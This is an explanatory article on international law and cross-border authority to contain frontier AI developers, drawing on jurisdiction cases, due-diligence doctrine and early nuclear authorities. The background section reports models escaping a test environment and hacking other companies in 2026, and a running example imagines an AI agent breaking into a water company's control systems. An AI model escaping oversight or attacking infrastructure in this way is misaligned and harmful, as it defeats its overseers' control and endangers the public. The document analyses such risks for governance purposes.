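# Cross-Border Enforcement Authority over Frontier AI Developers

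## Background: why an order to contain an AI system stops at a border

Cross-border enforcement authority over frontier AI developers is the power to make an AI company in another country stop or limit a dangerous system. No state has that power outside its own territory unless another state consents, and as of December 2026 no standing international body exists to exercise it. A government can write rules for a foreign developer, but they are harder to enforce because the people who could switch the system off and the machines it runs on may be in several other countries.

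A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different kinds of task) at or near the highest capability available. These companies are concentrated in the United States and China, which produced 64.5 per cent and 24.2 per cent of the notable models that appeared in 2024, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no frontier developer and must govern models from companies they "cannot license or tax".

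Legislators need a measurable threshold, and most have chosen the computing power used in training. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations. Schwab and colleagues use the same figure, so they don't count France or Canada as hosts, because outside estimates put the general-purpose models that Mistral AI and Cohere train there below it. But a developer can also increase a model's capability after training, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, estimates that an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations may need only 10²⁴ with enough of this additional computation. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives a general name to this fault, in which a legal rule's measurable proxy no longer serves the rule's purpose. Defining frontier models by capability avoids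 the fault but leads to arguments about who qualifies.

### What containment takes, and who has to do it

A containment measure is a step that stops or limits a dangerous AI system. A containment order is a legally binding instruction to take such a step. The main measures differ in who must act and in which country.

Halting a training run is the simplest containment measure. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and the developer's engineers can stop it with a command from headquarters even when the chips are on another continent. The data centre's operator can also shut the machines down on site. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI decided on its own to pause parts of its training for two weeks after its models escaped a test environment and hacked other companies. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) were still on hold in mid-August,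 as Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In its published safety policy, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" when a model reaches a critical level of risk, but the promise is voluntary, as Fortune noted in July in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026).

Whoever runs the network around the machines, usually the data-centre operator, can disconnect a cluster from the internet at the building. Telecoms companies elsewhere can block traffic from known addresses, but this is much less effective because a system that already has access to other computers can send its traffic through them.

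The weights are the numbers produced by training, and in practice they are the model, because anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it. The developer's staff secure them by restricting access or moving copies offline. Deleting them takes more work, because copies may sit in the training cluster, in backups, and in every data centre that handles users' requests. If staff miss one copy, the model can still be run, and an outside inspector has no simple way to confirm that every copy is gone.

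Withdrawing a model from use, everywhere or in one country only, takes a decision at the developer's headquarters. The developer then switches the model off in its own service and tells the cloud companies that resell it to do the same. This works as long as users reach the model through servers that the developer or its partners control.

That leaves computing power, which a cloud provider can cut off. Providers appeal to regulators because they are often separate companies from the developer and may answer to a different government. Ansari cites Heim and colleagues, who argue that providers could secure systems, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules against them. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* weighs nine policy areas and places oversight of compute providers among those with most to gain from international rules. But a developer that owns its data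 centres has no provider to cut it off. Ansari also rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling AI models in use, and found none adequate against a capable state running the model itself.

### Three kinds of jurisdiction

Each of these steps needs a person with the right credentials or access to a building, and the law of jurisdiction determines which government may compel that person. Kamminga's *Extraterritoriality* (2020), an entry in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of Public International Law, distinguishes three powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make rules. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is its authority to decide disputes, normally through courts. Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority to secure compliance, by searching, seizing, arresting or shutting down. For example, a state prescribes when it passes a statute requiring developers to stop training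 on command, adjudicates when a court rules that a developer broke the statute, and enforces when police enter the data centre.

A containment order is hard to classify under this scheme. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by European and Chinese lawyers, treats general rules as prescription but suggests that an order to a specific addressee, such as a demand that a cloud company hand over data, may already count as enforcement. If that is right, a regulator that emails a binding shutdown order to a company abroad arguably oversteps its authority by sending it, whether or not the company obeys.

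The distinction between making rules and enforcing them goes back to a collision on the high seas. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* hit the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* and cut it in two, killing eight Turkish nationals. The *Lotus* sailed on to Constantinople, where Turkish police arrested the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds. France objected that Turkey needed a rule of international law allowing it to try a foreigner for an act on a French ship. Turkey answered that it could try him unless a rule forbade it. The two governments put the question to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

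In 1927 the Court ruled for Turkey. It held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a custom or treaty permits it. But within its own territory, a state has wide discretion to apply its laws to people and events abroad. The Court found nothing to stop Turkey from treating the offence as committed on Turkish territory, because its effects occurred on a Turkish ship.

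The case is weaker authority than its fame suggests. The judges split six to six and the President's casting vote decided it, according to the *Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore*, written by one of the six who lost. Lawyers have also moved away from the part of the ruling that gave states wide freedom to apply their rules abroad. Kamminga and van Benthem and colleagues agree that a state now needs a real connection to the conduct, and that other states do protest when the connection is weak. The ban on enforcement on foreign soil without the host state's consent has survived intact, and Kamminga calls such enforcement "absolutely unlawful".

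An important detail of the case for AI companies is that Turkey could try Demons because his ship had carried him into a Turkish port. If the *Lotus* had turned back to Marseille, Turkish law would still have covered him, but Turkish police could not have arrested him there.

### Grounds for rules that reach abroad

Section 402 of the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, the American Law Institute's summary of the subject, lists the connections that states accept as a basis for jurisdiction. The first is territory, which covers conduct that begins in a state and is completed elsewhere, or begins elsewhere and is completed in the state. Van Benthem and colleagues argue that the place of completion has become the more useful test for online activity, because cloud companies spread their processing over many countries and can move it as they choose.

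Nationality lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they operate. It is disputed whether this power extends to foreign subsidiaries that those companies control. The effects principle lets a state regulate conduct abroad that has substantial consequences at home. American courts developed it in competition cases, notably one against the Aluminum Company of America in 1945, and the European Union has since relied on it against Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. There is no settled threshold for how large the effect must be. The protective principle lets a state regulate conduct abroad that threatens its security or other essential interests. Van Benthem and colleagues count China's Data Security Law as an example because it makes foreign data processing punishable if it harms Chinese national security. Kamminga calls the principle valid but uncertain because the conditions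 for using it are ill-defined.

These grounds overlap, and customary international law has no rule about whose claim comes first. Several states can therefore hold the same developer to different and even contradictory rules. Each still needs consent to enforce its rules in another's territory. States give this consent case by case or by treaty. The Netherlands, for example, let a Scottish court sit on Dutch soil to try two Libyans for the Lockerbie bombing. States also violate the consent requirement. In 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in a New Zealand harbour, and France later apologised and paid compensation.

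Police can order a cloud company on their own territory to fetch data from abroad, a practice that falls in a grey area between consent and trespass. Van Benthem and colleagues report that this is now the more common way to obtain evidence held overseas, partly because formal requests to other governments are slow and investigators may not know where the data is. Ryngaert (2023), in *Extraterritorial Enforcement Jurisdiction in Cyberspace*, cautions that a flexible attitude to such practices has a Western slant and that many states do not share it. An order to shut down a computing cluster in another country would also be much more intrusive than an order to fetch a file.

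### One developer, four states

Suppose a developer incorporated in state A trains a model in a rented data centre in B and serves users from machines in C. An agent built on the model (a version that acts on computers by itself) breaks into the control systems of a water company in D and interrupts the supply. A is the home state, B and C are territorial states, and D is the affected state.

| State | Basis for its rules | What it could order | What its own officials could do |
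|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nationality; territory, for decisions at headquarters | Every measure, worldwide | Search the offices, compel the staff who hold the credentials, prosecute directors |
| B | Territory | A halt to training, protection of the weights held there, an end to the rental | Enter the data centre, disconnect it, seize the machines |
| C | Territory | An end to service from its soil, protection of the weights held there | Switch off the servers that run the agent |
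| D | Territory, as the place where the break-in was completed; effects; possibly protection | On paper, much the same as A | Block traffic on its own networks, seize assets or arrest staff found in D |

A is the best placed to stop the agent, but it has to act through people. It can threaten an engineer with prosecution until the engineer logs in and shuts down the cluster in B, but it may not send its own officers there. B and C each hold half of the hardware. If C switches off its servers, the agent stops, but the developer can restart it by loading the weights from B onto machines in a fifth country. D suffered the harm and can do the least. It can defend its networks, arrest an executive who changes planes at its airport, and ask the other three for help. Such requests are already too slow for obtaining some electronic evidence, even though evidence only has to be copied, and a running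 agent may do its damage in hours.

D, the state under threat, may make rules for the developer but cannot compel it to comply, and the states that could compel it do not act. This is the simplest form of the jurisdictional gap. The size of the gap depends on the facts.

If D is a large market, it has market-access leverage, meaning it can threaten to exclude a foreign company. The developer may then comply worldwide to keep its customers in D. Lawyers disagree about how well this works for AI. Schwab and colleagues describe Christoph's argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, so strict rules in one market need not change the product in others. They contrast this with Iradukunda's point that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, which makes separate versions costly. For containment, Christoph's argument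 seems stronger. A developer can withdraw its model from D in an afternoon and continue training in B. D then has no market-access leverage left, and an agent can attack over the internet whether or not the developer has customers in D.

Now suppose that D is small again but the developer has published the weights for anyone to download. A loses most of its advantage. It can still stop the developer from training a successor, but the developer can no longer recall the model, and anyone with suitable hardware in any state can run it. Bengio and colleagues note that copying and modification outside controlled settings make misuse harder to prevent and trace. Users can also retrain the model to remove its built-in safeguards, though Ansari finds that controls on the platform hosting it can survive. To restrict use of the released model, each state is left to act separately against the cloud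 companies on its own soil, which does not reach people who run the model on their own hardware.

In the last case, the weights are private and A refuses to help. A may even forbid the developer to comply with D. Britain in 1980 and the European Union in 1996 passed blocking statutes, laws that prohibit obedience to certain foreign measures, in response to American rules that reached into their economies. After such statutes and strong diplomatic protests, the United States suspended enforcement of its 1996 law against foreign companies that dealt in property Cuba had expropriated. A's refusal does not necessarily defeat D's order, because B and C can shut down the training cluster and servers on their territory without A's permission. That would stop both the training and the service, but the developer would still have its staff, any copies of the weights at headquarters, and the option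 of renting computers elsewhere. If the developer keeps its offices, training cluster and servers all in A, D has no other country to ask for help.

### When the developer moves

Bengio and colleagues list four problems that states find harder to solve without strong international coordination: cross-border externalities, regulatory arbitrage (developers exploiting differences between countries' rules), unequal capacity to govern, and incompatible national standards. An externality is harm that falls on someone outside the decision. Here the developer and its home state, A, gain the revenue and prestige while the water company in D bears the damage, so A has less reason to be strict than if the harm fell at home. The same report also lists drawbacks of coordination: it limits sovereignty, leaves countries less room to experiment, and can mean long negotiations between governments that want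 different things.

OpenAI has warned that regulatory arbitrage, which means moving to escape stricter rules, will drive AI development to places with little oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes this warning and criticizes the reasoning behind it. It argues that the industry wrongly assumes safety rules slow development so much that a country must give them up to stay competitive, and that the popular image of a lawless Chinese AI sector is largely a myth. The warning is also a prediction by an interested party. A frontier developer cannot quickly move a working data centre or several thousand employees, but it can choose where to build the next cluster, which subsidiary holds the weights, and from which country it serves users. The threat of relocation is therefore probably weak against an emergency order and much stronger against a permanent law, which gives the company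 years to plan.

### Four ways for an order to fail

Containment can fail at a border because of a lack of legal authority, physical access or knowledge, or because the home state is unwilling to act. These causes call for different remedies.

Once harm has occurred, a lack of legal authority is the least common problem, because the accepted grounds for applying a state's rules abroad are so broad. That authority is less secure before harm occurs. The Restatement covers conduct that "has or is intended to have substantial effect" in a state, and acts "directed against" its security. A training run in B that might produce an uncontrollable model has had no effect in D, and nobody intends one. Demons did not intend the collision either, but eight people were already dead when Turkey arrested him. Kamminga's wording of the protective principle, which extends to events that "may constitute a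 threat" to essential interests, would serve D better, but D would then be relying on the vaguest of the accepted grounds.

A state's officials cannot carry out a valid order if they cannot physically reach the machine running the AI system or find every copy of its weights. A treaty can provide the consent they need to enter a building abroad, but they still could not recover weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

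In other cases the home state could act but prefers not to. Bengio and colleagues observe that governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of economic and strategic importance, and may hesitate to slow their own developers if they believe rivals are not taking comparable steps. Better legal drafting in D does not change this reluctance, but pressure or an agreement that the rivals stop together might.

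Knowledge may be the hardest to supply. Developers keep private much of what they know about problems in training and the results of internal tests. The leading developers also run systems in-house that are more capable than any they sell. D cannot order the containment of a model it doesn't know exists, and A may not know about it either. Many governments have set up bodies to test AI models and learn more about them, but in the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, almost none of those bodies has the power to act on its findings.

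## 1941 to 2025: the home state's duty to prevent harm abroad

In the water company example, state A could stop the agent but may prefer not to. International law limits that choice. Every state has a due diligence duty, meaning it must take reasonable steps to stop activities under its control from seriously harming other states. This duty applies even without an AI treaty because it is part of customary international law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. Arbitrators and judges developed the duty over eight decades, mostly in environmental disputes.

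### A smelter and a minefield

Fumes from a privately owned lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted over the border and damaged crops and timber in Washington State. In 1935 Canada and the United States agreed to put the dispute to a tribunal. In 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000 for harm between 1932 and 1937, according to InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law.

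The tribunal's second decision, in 1941, dealt with future damage and held that no state may "use or permit the use of its territory" to cause injury by fumes in another. The rule applies when the consequences are serious and the evidence is "clear and convincing", in the wording that UNEP, the UN's environment programme, reproduces. Because of the word "permit", the rule covered a plant that Canada did not own. The tribunal also ordered the smelter to stop causing damage and set limits on its sulphur dioxide emissions. This comes close to a containment order, since an international body was telling a private plant how to operate. But both governments had already promised, in Article XII of the treaty reprinted in *Trail Smelter Arbitration (US v. Canada)*, to do whatever the decision required.

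The next case, the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel case* (1949), concerned naval mines rather than pollution. On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers, the *Saumarez* and the *Volage*, struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. The British navy had swept the channel in 1944 and checked it again in 1945, so someone had laid the mines recently. Britain suspected two Yugoslav ships but could not prove it. The court never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible. The vote was eleven to five, according to IILJ's *Summary of Relevant Aspects of Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (2016), from a law institute at New York University.

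Albania's responsibility depended on whether it knew about the mines. The Court refused to infer knowledge merely from Albania's control of its waters. But that control also kept Britain from gathering direct proof, so the Court allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence. Albania had watched the strait closely enough to fire towards British cruisers that May. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore, and laying the field would have taken at least two hours. The Court's naval experts sent a blacked-out motor ship past the coast on a moonless night, and observers near one of the Albanian lookout posts could see and hear it. The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the minelaying and should have warned the ships. It held that a state must not "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate the rights of others.

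For AI, the duty to warn may be the most useful part of the judgment. If a government learns that an agent has escaped from a developer in its territory, it should warn the states in danger, even if it cannot stop the agent.

The Court also held that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping the channel for mines three weeks after the explosions. British minesweepers had acted against Albania's wishes and taken two mines away for examination, which Britain defended as self-help. So even a state that has lost sailors may not enter foreign waters to remove the danger or collect the evidence. The same reasoning would count against D if it sent engineers into B's data centre.

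### How much care is enough

Neither case covered in much detail what a careful government does before an accident. The International Law Commission (2001), the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, addressed this in its articles on preventing transboundary harm. One of its examples was the 1986 accident at the Swiss chemical company Sandoz, which polluted the Rhine. Switzerland admitted it had failed to regulate the industry with due diligence.

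Under the articles, a state must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm abroad, or at least to minimise the risk. This covers activities with a low probability of causing disaster, which is how many people would describe the risk of the worst AI accidents. A state must also keep looking for activities that carry such risks. It cannot plead that its own laws are too weak. The Commission cites the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, which concerned warships that British shipyards supplied to the Confederacy. The tribunal criticised Britain for overlooking its obligation to amend insufficient laws. By that reasoning, A cannot excuse itself by saying that no statute lets its regulator halt a training run.

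The Commission placed the duty first on the state where the activity takes place, and gave territorial jurisdiction priority when jurisdictions compete. In the water company example, this suggests that the duty falls on B and C, which host the machines, at least as much as on A. Where several states have jurisdiction over the same activity, each must comply with the duty.

It is less clear that the articles cover AI at all. They apply only to harm through "physical consequences", a condition the Commission added to exclude the effects of monetary and economic policy. The harm must also follow from the nature of the activity, without an intervening policy decision. In the Commission's example, a weapons stockpile may explode by accident but does not by itself lead to war. An agent that escapes on its own seems closer to the explosion, while a criminal's use of stolen weights seems closer to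 the war. But software does not fit easily into a test that refers to natural laws, and D might do better to rely on *Corfu Channel*, where the Court imposed no such condition.

The articles are also only a draft. The UN General Assembly "took note" of them (Pemmaraju 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), and the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* page lists no treaty based on them. States are therefore not bound by a provision that would have let either side in an unresolved dispute insist on an impartial fact-finding commission, which would have been valuable against a secretive developer.

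The 2011 opinion on seabed mining addresses a situation closer to that of a government and a private developer. A company may mine the seabed beyond national waters only if a state sponsors it. In 2010 the International Seabed Authority, which licenses the miners, asked what legal obligations sponsoring states have. A chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea answered in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). A sponsoring state must do its utmost to make the company comply, but it does not have to guarantee the result. The standard is stricter for riskier activities and can become stricter as knowledge improves. It also applies where the science is insufficient, provided there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

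The chamber added that a sponsoring state needs laws, administrative measures and a way to enforce them, and that a contract with the company is not enough. A government that relied on a developer's voluntary safety policy would fail this test. However, the chamber based the requirement partly on the wording of the law of the sea convention, so it may not apply fully to AI. The chamber also held rich and poor sponsors to the same general duty, because otherwise mining companies would set up in lenient "States 'of convenience'". AI developers could also set up in states with lenient rules.

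In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on climate change at the General Assembly's request. According to the American Society of International Law, it was only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the Court's history. The Court held that states must prevent significant harm to the climate and called the standard of care "stringent". States must pass suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly. The Court also rejected the defence that no single country can be held responsible because so many contribute to climate change. An injured state may bring a claim against each state that breached its duty.

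D could use much of this, but A could fairly reply that AI is different. The Court based the stringent standard on the universal and urgent risk of climate change, and it had decades of reports from an intergovernmental scientific panel to rely on. Governments have no comparable agreed account of the risks from AI. The opinion is also non-binding, though it carries weight as the Court's view of the law.

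### Whose act is it?

A state answers only for conduct that international law treats as its own, a link called attribution. A private developer's conduct is usually not attributed to the state. ITLOS names two exceptions, which apply when the state has given the company governmental powers or has adopted the company's conduct as its own. The Commission's separate articles on state responsibility, also from 2001, add conduct that the state directs or controls. If A's intelligence service had told the developer to attack the water company, D could treat the attack as A's. Licensing the developer or buying its models would not normally be enough.

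D's claim therefore has to rest on A's own failure to regulate. The International Court of Justice said in 2025 that when a state fails to regulate private emitters with due diligence, the wrongful act is that failure, and a claimant need not attribute the emissions to the state. The Trail tribunal was less precise, holding Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct.

This leaves a gap in liability. If A regulates carefully but the developer still causes enormous damage and cannot pay, A owes nothing, because international law does not make states insurers of their companies. ITLOS identified the same gap in seabed mining and suggested a trust fund. The polluter-pays principle does not fill the gap, since the International Court of Justice found that it does not apply directly between states unless a treaty provides for it.

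### What the affected state would have to prove

Foreseeability is probably the easiest element for D to prove. The International Law Commission asks what a properly informed observer would have known, so the ignorance of A's officials is no defence. Because agents escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026, A could hardly call a similar escape unforeseeable. D would find it harder to prove that a wholly new kind of failure was foreseeable.

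D must also show that the harm was significant. The Commission sets this threshold above "detectable" but below "serious", and looks for a real and measurable effect on things like health, property or industry. An interrupted water supply would qualify, but a few hours of nuisance traffic on a government website probably would not.

D must first trace the attack to the developer's agent, using logs that may be on servers in B and C. To obtain compensation, it must also show that A's failure caused the damage. The International Court of Justice requires a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus", and ITLOS has declined to presume one. A could argue that the agent would have escaped even under the best available rules. If the judges agreed, D would get no compensation but might still win a finding of breach, because the Court requires proof that the breach caused damage only for reparation.

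The last element, lack of care, is likely to be the main point of dispute. The Commission uses accepted international standards as a reference point for judging a state's laws, and AI has few. A can point to a statute, a testing institute and its correspondence with the developer. D has to show that these were inadequate, although A holds most of the evidence. The allowance for circumstantial evidence in *Corfu Channel* helps D, but less than it helped Britain, because Albania's lookouts could see the minelayers from the shore, whereas A's regulators may not know what a developer is running. D's better argument is that the regulators had a duty to find out.

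### Courts and countermeasures

If D proves a breach, A must end it, repair the damage and, if the circumstances call for it, offer assurances that the breach will not recur. To end the breach, A must start regulating properly, but it does not necessarily have to shut down the model D is worried about.

D also needs a court that can hear the case, and an international court can decide a dispute between states only if both have consented. Canada consented to the Trail tribunal by treaty, and Albania signed a special agreement with Britain before the 1949 judgment. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never made such an acceptance. To sue either of these two main home states there, D would need a treaty in force with that state that gives the Court jurisdiction over the dispute.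 Even if D wins, payment may be slow. The Court fixed Albania's compensation to Britain later in 1949, but the two states settled only in the 1990s.

A running agent would keep operating while a case was pending, so D would ask for provisional measures, which are urgent orders to protect the parties' rights until judgment. International courts can issue these orders quickly but can do little if local officials ignore them. On 2 March 1999 Germany asked the International Court of Justice to stop Arizona from executing a German national, Walter LaGrand. The Court made the order the next day, and Arizona executed him within hours. In 2001 the Court ruled that such orders are binding. D could take a final judgment to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto enforcement.

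An international tribunal can issue an urgent order despite scientific doubt. In 1999 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) to restrain Japan's fishing for southern bluefin tuna. According to ITLOS, it could not "conclusively assess the scientific evidence" but ordered measures anyway. The order lapsed in 2000, when an arbitral tribunal decided that it had no jurisdiction over the dispute. The case is an encouraging precedent for a state that fears an AI model it cannot inspect, but even emergency relief requires a plausible basis for finding that the other state consented to jurisdiction.

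Without a court, D may take countermeasures. These are acts that would normally breach D's obligations to A, but the law excuses them because A broke its obligations first. For example, D might suspend the access to its market that a trade treaty guarantees to A's cloud companies. Under the Commission's articles on state responsibility, D may act only against the responsible state and only to induce it to comply. The response must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible, and D may not use force. Normally D must first call on A to comply and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. D must stop once A complies.

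These limits cause problems in an AI emergency. D cannot punish A for what has already happened. D also cannot use a countermeasure against A to justify disabling servers in C, because C may have done nothing wrong. If D wrongly concludes that A breached its duty, D's own response becomes unlawful. A small state that suspends a trade concession may hurt itself more than it hurts A.

Other states might also have a claim against A if A owes the duty to all of them. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains that the 2025 opinion took this view of climate obligations. An uninjured state may then demand that the breach stop, but it cannot claim reparation for itself. No court has said that duties concerning AI are owed to all states.

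### Does the duty already close the gap?

On paper, there is a good case that it does. The duty binds A, B and C today. It applies before anyone is hurt, since the International Court of Justice held that a state can be responsible for a breach that causes no damage. It also requires a state to give itself the legal powers it lacks. A defender of existing law could say that the jurisdictional gap exists because states have not done what they are already required to do, and that they could ignore a new treaty just as easily.

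The duty's weakness is that it lets A decide what to do. ITLOS declined to tell sponsoring states which measures to adopt, and the International Law Commission gave threatened states a right to be consulted but no veto. D can therefore argue that A regulates too loosely, but it cannot require A to halt a particular training run. A court's order would also go to A's government and reach the developer only if A passed it on. In practice the duty mostly works after harm has occurred, when D has a visible injury and A's failure is easier to identify. The emission limits at Trail show that the duty can do more, but Canada had agreed to obey them and the fumes had already done damage.

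People harmed by AI developed abroad may recover little compensation. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, looks at compensation rather than the home state's duty, and finds national liability law badly suited to AI harm that crosses borders. If a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model and the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients have a fairly clear claim against the local firm, but the American company's liability is unsettled. Tran also argues that rules made in advance cannot anticipate every failure of systems that change as people use them, so governments need to prepare to deal with harm after it happens as well as to prevent it.

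One model is the Paris Convention of 1960 on nuclear power. Under its present terms, as Tran describes them, a reactor's operator is liable without proof of fault. At least €700 million of private insurance comes first, then €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member states together. Under a similar scheme for AI, the water company would not have to prove that A had been careless. But Tran doubts that the model would transfer easily. A reactor has one obvious operator, while an AI product may involve a developer and several smaller firms that could never pay. Public money might cover the losses while the companies kept the profits, and rivalry between the United States and China makes any agreement harder. Such a scheme also would not stop a dangerous system. The Paris Convention provides money after a reactor accident, but the country where the reactor stands decides whether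 to shut it down.

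## 1946 to 1990: the first international authorities over atomic energy

In 1946 the United States proposed taking control of dangerous nuclear plants away from every national government, including its own. The Soviet Union refused, and the two bodies that governments set up a decade later have narrower powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) deals with states and cannot close a plant. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, can give orders to companies as well as states, and in 1990 it placed one company under outside administration.

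### An authority that would own the plants

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission and asked it to propose controls. Only the United States then had atomic bombs. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, led the committee that prepared the American position. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company called the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the committee's panel of advisers, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The committee published the Acheson-Lilienthal report in March.

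Lilienthal's panel rejected the idea of banning atomic weapons and sending inspectors to check each country's plants. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so the inspectors would have to judge what its managers intended. They would also need to know as much as the engineers they were checking, and the panel doubted that good scientists would choose a career in policing.

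The panel therefore divided atomic energy into dangerous and safe activities. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or manage the dangerous ones, which were uranium mining, enrichment and large-scale plutonium production. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. An inspector who found a secret enrichment plant would not have to prove what it was for, because any such plant outside the Authority's control would break the agreement. The Authority would also do its own research so that its staff did not fall behind.

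The panel expected that a government might one day seize the Authority's plants on its soil. It therefore proposed spreading the plants among countries, so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing them and the others would have time to respond.

A similar division for AI might reserve the largest training runs for an international body. Inspectors would then only have to find large unauthorised runs, without working out what the models were for. But every bomb programme needed uranium ore, whereas a limit on training runs would not cover capability added after training.

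President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, and Baruch did so on 14 June 1946. The Baruch Plan kept the international authority and added punishment for violations such as possessing a bomb, seizing a plant or obstructing the Authority's work. Baruch insisted that no permanent member of the UN Security Council should be able to veto punishment. Acheson thought this was a mistake because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were, and he expected Moscow to see the clause as an attempt to put the UN behind an American threat.

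### Control first, disarmament later

Under Baruch's timetable, the control system had to be working before the United States stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had. One of the Authority's early tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, including deposits in the Soviet Union.

The Soviet Union would therefore have given up its secrecy at the start in return for American disarmament at the end. If the process broke down halfway, foreigners would know where Soviet mines and factories were, and the United States would still have its bombs. The United States and its allies could also expect a majority in the Authority, which would give them a large say in when each stage was complete. Baruch was also asking the Soviet Union to give up its veto, which protected it from being outvoted in the Security Council, on the most important military question of the day. Soviet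 officials objected to foreign managers running part of their economy as well.

Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months of the ban taking effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and negotiators would work out international controls separately. This reversed the problem the Soviets had with Baruch's plan, because the United States would lose its bombs before it had any way to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

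At the end of December the UN commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposal went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. The American timetable gave Stalin a good reason to refuse even if he had been willing to bargain, but he might have refused any plan that left him without a bomb. He had launched a crash bomb programme in August 1945, four years before the first Soviet test.

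An agreement to halt frontier AI training could stall at the same point. A state whose developers are ahead would want inspections in place before it stopped, while states that are behind would want it to stop first. The last step is also harder to verify for AI than for bombs, because a copy of the weights may survive deletion.

### The IAEA: orders to states

President Eisenhower made a smaller proposal on 8 December 1953. States would give nuclear material to an international agency for peaceful use, gradually reducing the amount available for weapons. Bechhoefer and Stein, who both advised the American side in the negotiations, describe them in *Atoms for Peace* (1957). By May 1954 the United States was telling the Soviet Union that the plan was not meant to control atomic weapons. The Soviet Union joined the drafting group in November 1955. All eighty-two states at the final conference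 supported the agency's Statute, and seventy signed it on 26 October 1956. It entered into force in July 1957.

The IAEA's Statute requires it to respect "the sovereign rights of States". The Agency applies safeguards (inspections and accounting to detect military use) to projects it has assisted, and to other activities if the states involved ask. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty made inspection much more common, because states without nuclear weapons promised to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. But each state still concludes an agreement with the Agency, and the treaty gave the Agency no power over the companies that run the plants.

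Article XII, which the East German law gazette Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974) reprinted in English, sets out the procedure for violations. If inspectors find, for example, that a state has taken uranium from an assisted reactor for military use, they report to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to correct the violation at once and informs all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not comply within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment, and the Agency can suspend the state's membership rights.

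None of these measures closes the reactor. The Board has no authority over the reactor's operator, and a state that ignores the Board keeps control of the building and the staff. Losing assistance may eventually stop a reactor that needs imported fuel, but a state with its own uranium and engineers can keep its reactor running. Only the Security Council can go further, by making decisions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter that bind all member states. It later did so over Iraq, North Korea and Iran, but each permanent member can veto such a decision.

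A small part of Baruch's idea survived. The Board makes most decisions by simple majority and no member has a veto, so a powerful state cannot by itself block a finding against it or a report to the Security Council. It can still stop the Council from acting on the report if it or an ally has a permanent seat.

The Agency's inspections were tied to its assistance, and Bechhoefer and Stein expected that the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada, which already produced substantial amounts of fissionable material, would not ask for help in the foreseeable future. The Agency would therefore have had the least access to the most advanced programmes. An AI agency that offered computing power in return for inspection would probably have the same problem. Countries without frontier developers might accept, but the United States and China would have little reason to. Later proposals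 for an "IAEA for AI" have to solve this problem as well as the lack of a power to shut anything down.

### Euratom: orders to companies

Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the Euratom Treaty in March 1957. It entered into force on 1 January 1958 and has never been significantly amended, according to Fouquet's *Nuclear Policy in the EU from a Legal and Institutional Point-of-View*. The safeguards chapter of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) applies directly to the companies that handle nuclear material. They must describe their installations to the European Commission, Euratom's executive body, and keep records that account for their material.

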